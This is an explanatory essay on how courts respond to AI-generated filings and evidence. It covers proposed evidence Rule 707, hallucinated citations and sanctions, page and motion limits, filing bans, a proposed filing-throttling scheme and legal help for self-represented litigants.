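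According to Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. It is hard to tell from published rulings who is right, because courts usually don't rule on a program's output unless someone challenges it.

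In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The party offering the output would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The new definition is still wide enough that it could cover a fairly simple spreadsheet, because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

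The hardest problem arises after the judge admits the evidence. A party might need an expert to satisfy the judge before trial but could then show the jury the output alone, and the opponent cannot cross-examine a program. The committee's draft note suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes, but similar cautions did not change people's decisions in the bail experiment described earlier. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* therefore raises a good question about whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question.

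The committee did not send the new draft out for comment but planned to have technical experts examine it at its autumn meeting, which LexVisio (2026) dates to 15 October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By the autumn, Law360 described the project as held up by the burden for litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. Rule 707 was therefore still a proposal in November 2026.

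Even if it took effect, it would not bind the state courts that hear most debt and eviction cases, or cover the software courts use themselves. But judges can ask the questions in the draft note without a new rule. At a conference, a judge could ask whether anyone has tested the program in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it, and whether the other side can reproduce its output.

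### An eviction case with a 120-page defence

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant over three months' unpaid rent, totalling $4,800. The tenant has no lawyer and uses a chatbot to write a 120-page defence with 12 arguments and 60 citations. The hour figures below are assumptions.

If everyone reads everything, the landlord's lawyer needs nine hours to check the defence, four to write a reply and one for the hearing. A court attorney also needs nine hours to check the defence, plus one to write a memo for the judge. In a busy eviction court, though, everyone is more likely to skim the defence and hold a 15-minute hearing.

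Under the redesign, a program first turns the defence into a three-page summary with links to the original pages, and both sides correct it. At a half-hour conference, the judge asks the tenant about each argument. The tenant can't explain nine of them and no longer wants to rely on them. She still argues that she paid for March in cash, that the heating was broken for six weeks, and that the landlord sued before the notice period had ended. These three arguments depend on 25 pages and ten citations, which take 100 minutes to check, so the landlord's lawyer needs no extra days.

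The judge tells the landlord to bring the March receipts and bank deposits, and the tenant to bring her messages about the heating. The court attorney checks the notice dates and the citations. The attorney also looks at the nine dropped arguments, because a tenant may be unable to explain a legally valid defence. A one-hour hearing follows. If the tenant loses, she sees the order several days before anyone can change the locks.

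| Hours spent by | Everyone reads everything | Everyone skims | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 4 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Landlord's lawyer | 14 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Court attorney | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Judge | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 30.5 | 6.5 | 15 |

The redesign takes half as long as reading everything, and it may reveal more. Reading the document for nine hours would not show whether the landlord took the cash, but asking about the receipts might. Skimming is by far the fastest option, but a judge who skims could easily miss a cash payment described on page 87. That payment could decide the case in some states, where a notice that demands too much rent is invalid.

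### Would the extra steps cost too much?

The extra steps add delay and cost compared with what busy courts do now. In the example, the redesign takes 4.5 hours of the court's time, while skimming takes one. If the redesign lowered the chance of a wrongful eviction by ten percentage points, the court would spend 35 extra hours for each one it prevented (3.5 ÷ 0.1). That seems reasonable when someone could lose their home, but it would be hard to justify for a disputed $50 late fee, so the court should reserve the full procedure for cases that meet one of the triggers.

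If the conference adds two weeks and the tenant pays nothing in that time, the delay also costs the landlord about $750 in rent. The court could reduce the delay by holding the conference on the first hearing date or by video. It could also order the tenant to pay the current rent into court while the case continues, although a strict version of that rule would shut out tenants who have a good defence but no money.

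Conferences about AI could also create new disputes, with each side accusing the other of using a chatbot. The judge can prevent many of these disputes by refusing to discuss who used AI unless the answer affects a fact or source in the case. Similarly, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia wants to hear about improper use if it could undermine the integrity of the case, for example because the material may be false or misleading.

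The total time required depends mostly on how many cases need the full procedure. In a court with 10,000 eviction cases a year, using it for 5% of them would take about 1,750 more hours than skimming, roughly the work of one full-time employee. If chatbots made long defences common enough to raise that share to 30%, the extra work would require about six full-time employees.

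## Can courts limit the flow of filings without shutting people out?

Holding a conference about every long filing would leave judges no time for hearings, so courts also try to reduce the volume of filings. The usual measures differ widely in whom they burden.

| Measure | Cost to an honest filer | Cost to an abusive filer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit | Time to cut the text, or a request for more pages | Almost none, because AI shortens text in seconds | A rule, with exceptions from the judge |
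| Limit on motions | A good motion may need permission | High, because each extra motion needs permission | The judge |
| Certificate that sources exist | Hours of checking, and access to a database | None until somebody catches a false one | The filer signs and the judge enforces |
| Fee | $405 to open a federal case, unless the court waives it | The same $405, however many papers follow | Lawmakers and court administrators, with waivers from the judge |
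| Sanction | Worry about an innocent mistake | Anything from a warning to tens of thousands of dollars | The judge, after hearing from the filer |
| Early screening | A good claim may fail because it is badly explained | The case ends before the opponent has to answer | The judge, often with staff attorneys |
| Filing ban | A lawyer's fee, or a judge's permission | The same | Judges impose it and clerks apply it |

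### Shorter papers and fewer motions

Jacob Waage, chief judge of the court in Frederiksberg, Denmark, says a dispute over a defective car should need a statement of claims of three or four pages. Colliander (2026) reports in *120 sidor om en trasig bil* that such documents now run to as many as 120 pages, with long summaries of judgments and discussions of human rights. Johann Herzog, an appeal judge, sees the same trend in all Danish courts. Neither judge can prove that AI is the cause, but Waage has seen filings in which the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's reply.

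Denmark's Supreme Court recommends a maximum of 10 to 20 pages for filings, while the lower courts have no such guidance. At two minutes a page, a 20-page limit would cut the reading time for a 120-page document from four hours to 40 minutes. The real saving would be smaller, because Danish courts generally have to examine every legal question a party raises, and a chatbot can easily fit a dozen arguments into 20 pages. Herzog reports that a hearing that used to take a day can now take a day and a half.

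Page limits are less harsh on self-represented litigants than they used to be. Many of them lack the skill to cut a long text, but AI can now do much of that work for them.

Limits on motions reduce volume more directly. Some American federal judges allow each side one motion for summary judgment and require permission for more. Before certain motions, many judges in New York's federal courts want a letter of up to three pages, which they can read in a few minutes. A strict limit could hurt a party whose opponent keeps withholding evidence, since that party needs a new motion each time. The judge could avoid this by not counting the party's successful motions.

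### Do certificates and fines make people check?

Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains that the rule replaced differing local orders about AI. After hearing from the signer, judges can punish a false certificate with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A rule about accuracy makes more sense than one about AI, because a false citation does the same harm whether a person or an AI tool invented it.

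Ontario requires a similar statement in written arguments. In a 2026 case described in Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts*, the judge found the omission deliberate and did not rely on the argument at all.

Signing a certificate that citations have been checked is much quicker than checking them. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs five hours to check 60 citations, skipping the check saves $1,500. If courts catch one false certificate in ten, the penalty has to exceed $15,000 to make checking cheaper. Actual penalties vary widely. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99, one cent less than the amount that requires a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. In another California case, described in Cal Attorneys Fees' *Appeal Sanctions*, the losing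 side had to pay about $59,000 to its opponent and $15,000 to the court's clerk for a frivolous appeal partly based on invented material. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may deter more than either penalty.

Sanctions also take up judges' time. Property Insurance Coverage Law reports that one Florida appeal court found 46 instances of invented authority in a lawyer's briefs and wrote sixteen pages, mainly to deal with the lawyer's conduct. By August 2026, a database cited in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) listed 497 American cases in which lawyers had relied on AI hallucinations.

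Some Canadian courts and tribunals disregard arguments that depend on invented cases. Sookman (2026) gives examples involving a paralegal and two self-represented litigants in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting*. Disregarding these arguments takes little extra time, and a person who made an honest mistake loses only the argument that the false case supported. But it does little to discourage anyone from trying again.

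New York judges have mostly been lenient with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in a year where state judges issued sanctions or warnings over false material. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a big fine. A fine wouldn't give them access to a legal database, so leniency seems right for a first mistake by someone who had no good way to check.

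But the opponent still has to pay a lawyer to find the errors. In August 2026, a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal (California Courts, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026). A court could warn litigants the first time they file such errors and shift the costs to them only if they do it again.

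### Fees and early screening

The $405 federal filing fee is about twice what most state courts charge, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, yet self-represented cases nearly doubled. One weakness of the fee is that it covers the whole case, however many documents a litigant files. Donald Sauve of Minnesota used ChatGPT and Claude to sue his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge, and followed the complaint with 50 more filings, so a $405 fee would come to about $8 per document.

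In this case, Judge Patrick Schiltz refused to sift through hundreds of pages and ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". Shredding is a poor method because nobody can later check whether any of the papers had merit. The clerk could instead return them or keep them in an inactive file with little effort.

Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it. By law, they must dismiss such a case if it is frivolous or does not state a valid claim, and they can do so before the defendant has to respond. This protects defendants well, but the duty applies only when the plaintiff cannot afford the fee. A judge can also dismiss a hopeless case from someone who paid, but that law does not require anyone to check for one. It would be fairer to screen the kinds of claim that most often turn out to be hopeless, and to let people correct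 a badly explained complaint before the court dismisses it.

### Florida's warning and its filing bans

In September 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised the filings of a lawyer, Jaclyn Soroka, in a divorce case, mainly for their length and incoherence. "Busy courts can drown in a flood of filings that are difficult to navigate," the three judges wrote, as quoted in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026). Florida's new certificate would not have helped with that, because a filing can be long and confusing even when every case it cites is real.

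The judges gave Soroka ten days to explain, without using AI, why they should not sanction her. She sent an 82-page response, which the judges wrote avoided the question. In October they referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, according to Colliander (2026) in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”*. Soroka told Law.com that she does not use AI to generate court filings.

The dispute also shows how much work a weak argument can create. Soroka claimed that the trial judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name, citing misspellings in a draft transcript. In response, the appeal court noted that the transcript also contained 61 misspellings of nine other people's names.

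On 18 November the same court imposed a filing ban on Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. The clerk must now reject anything he files in the case unless a Florida lawyer in good standing has signed it. Jones averaged about four filings a month over 19 months, while a lawyer quoted by Futurism described a couple who sent five, ten or twelve AI-generated filings a day.

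Florida courts used these bans long before AI. In a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the state's Supreme Court justified them on the ground that frivolous filings take judicial time from other litigants. Before imposing a ban, a court must give the person notice and a chance to respond. In *Jones v. State* (2017), which concerned a different man, a Florida District Court of Appeal reversed a ban because the trial judge had provided neither.

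Filing bans save courts a lot of work but don't eliminate it. One court barred a prisoner, Ulysses Brown, in 2009 and had received five more papers from him by 2017, according to Florida District Courts of Appeal's *Ulysses Brown v. Walter A. McNeil* (2017). The clerk rejected each one and wrote to tell him.

A person under the ban needs a lawyer to file a claim, and few lawyers will want to sign one for someone whom judges have called abusive, even if the claim is good. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Polo, 2026), a self-represented man from Miami asks the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state can restrict a poor litigant in this way without notice or a hearing, though the Court takes very few such cases.

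A lawyer's signature is also an unreliable filter, as Soroka's filings suggest. On one Friday in March 2026, six American courts issued opinions noting false citations or quotations, and four of the six involved lawyers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026). Lucas (2025) describes *Russell v. Mells*, in which a self-represented woman won her appeal and the apparently invented citation came from the opposing lawyer.

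California and England let people who are barred from filing ask a judge for permission. If each request had to fit on one page and took ten minutes to read, 70 requests would take a judge less than 12 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend keeping the court open to someone who may one day have a good claim.

### "An unlimited audience"

A court can also spend less time answering filings. On 7 October 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v. Gerber*, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to litigants whose AI-generated submissions are irrelevant. She added that judges will not always have time to explain at length why such an argument is baseless. Mach (2026) quotes both passages in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*.

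A judge can fairly address only some of a litigant's arguments if the judge has looked at every one and explains in a sentence or two why the others don't matter. The danger is that a good argument gets lost among ten bad ones and the litigant can't tell whether anyone read it. Griffin identified no specific AI error in the submissions before her, although one party had told her he used AI. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, told Mach that the province already has too few judges to hear each day's applications, and that AI is at most one of the causes.

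### What AI drafting does for people without lawyers

Some of the new filings come from people with good claims who previously could not write them down. Judge Michael Scudder of the federal appeals court in Chicago has written that AI offers "great promise for enhancing access to justice", as The Decoder reports. New York guaranteed lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction in 2017, but up to half of them still come to court without one, according to the legal aid lawyer Sateesh Nori.

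Vermont's federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but it received more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all of the growth came from people asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their long-pending applications. Online guides told them to draft the petition with Microsoft Copilot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. These petitions burden a small court, but many of the filers probably had a real grievance.

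AI can also make a filing clearer. Sauve wrote his first complaint by hand, and his second was neatly typed. Some judges find AI-assisted papers easier to follow. Published rulings are a poor guide to how often this happens, because judges rarely write about filings that cause no trouble.

Limits fall hardest on self-represented litigants. A lawyer knows how to ask for more pages, can look up a citation and can sign a client's papers. Someone with a disability may depend on AI to write at all, but in May 2026 a Florida appeal court held that disability law did not entitle a self-represented litigant to use it (Perez, 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*). The ruling is less harsh than it sounds, because the court was dealing with misleading arguments and false citations.

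The people a limit keeps out are also hard to count, because a court's statistics show the hours it saves but not the people who never file. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 self-represented complaints have merit, and a new rule discourages half of the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. The court receives 470 fewer complaints, and 20 people with good claims give up. If each complaint takes an hour, the court saves 23.5 hours for each good claim it loses.

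### Slowing filings without judging them

Deciding which filings are abusive uses up the reading time that limits are supposed to save. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes slowing submissions based on features a program can count, so nobody has to judge the content first. The proposal covers patent offices, journals and courts.

The program gives each filing a score:

*S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …*

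Each *x* is the filing's count of one feature, such as pages, divided by the median for past filings. Each *w* is a weight the court estimates from records of how long filings took to read. The court raises any *x* below 1 to 1, so a filer can't offset too many pages by citing very few cases.

If the medians are 30 pages and 15 citations and both weights are 1, the tenant's 120-page defence with 60 citations scores 4 × 4 = 16. That is four times a threshold of 4. In Naito's example of how this could work, the filer then has to wait at an office that checks her identity at the start and the end. With a base time of two hours, she would wait eight hours and receive a code that admits this one document to the queue. A 25-page version with ten citations would score 1 and enter the queue without a wait. Each person also has an allowance of filings, and any filings beyond it also require a wait.

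A defence legally counts as filed on the day the defendant submits it, so she would not miss her deadline while it waits to be read. The court also caps the hours that judges and staff spend reading each week and carries unfinished work over to the next week.

Naito makes people wait instead of charging them a fee, because a fee large enough to affect a big company would exclude many others. A company could still pay people to wait, but it would need a separate wait for each of 1,000 oversized filings.

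Nobody has tried the full scheme. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if filers learned to beat the score within about six years, and Naito accepts that they might do so in one or two. After the European Patent Office introduced a similar charge in 2008, with higher fees for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A chatbot could likewise fit all 12 of the tenant's arguments into 25 pages.

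The weekly cap ensures that nobody has to rush, but the backlog will keep growing if more reading arrives each week than the cap allows.

The scheme would create other problems. The cap protects judges but not opponents. If the landlord's deadline to respond runs from the filing date, his lawyer has to read all 120 pages immediately. If it runs from the day the document enters the queue, a tenant can delay an eviction by filing a long defence. Waiting eight hours costs an hourly worker a day's pay, while someone with a grudge may not mind the wait. Urgent cases would need an exemption, and some people would present ordinary requests as urgent.

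Naito recognises many of these difficulties and does not recommend the waiting rooms as they stand. Naito suggests that journals and private platforms try the milder parts first, and considers a cap on each person's filings much harder to justify in litigation, where access is a right. A court could still adopt the secured filing date and the score, and hold a short conference when a filing scores high. This would break Naito's rule against spending reviewers' time on oversized filings, but half an hour of questions could save several hours of reading.

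### Fewer pages through better help

Court forms reduce reading by asking only for what the judge needs, and they leave less room for AI text. If a form cuts the reading time per filing from 40 minutes to ten, the court's workload falls unless the form causes the number of filings to at least quadruple. A one-page form with the application date and the agency's usual processing time would suit the Vermont petitions, although most of them would be unnecessary if the agency worked faster.

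Many American courts already offer online interviews that turn a person's answers into a completed form. These interviews could also warn people before they file in the wrong court. Sauve's first complaint failed because the federal court had no jurisdiction, and nobody had told him so before he filed it. It is unclear whether these tools reduce the total number of filings, since they also make filing easier. The Provincial Court of BC's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026) takes a cheaper approach and tells people to review AI-generated material carefully. That is good advice, but the people who have to do the checking are the least equipped to do it.

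The evidence for help from people is better. In a 2009 study of California courts, John Greacen estimated that workshops for self-represented litigants cost about a quarter of what they saved the courts, mainly by avoiding unnecessary hearings. His estimate relied on assumptions about how many hearings the workshops prevented. In a randomised experiment in New York City's housing court, which Carroll Seron and colleagues published in 2001, 22% of the tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of those without. Cases with lawyers took longer, but the lawyers seemed to reduce the number of motions, especially after judgment.

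Limited advice is cheaper than a lawyer for the whole case, but it achieves less. In a Massachusetts eviction experiment published in 2013, James Greiner and colleagues gave all the tenants some help with their forms and offered full representation to a randomly chosen group. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Help with forms may save judges a good deal of reading, but it is a weak substitute for a lawyer when someone could lose their home.
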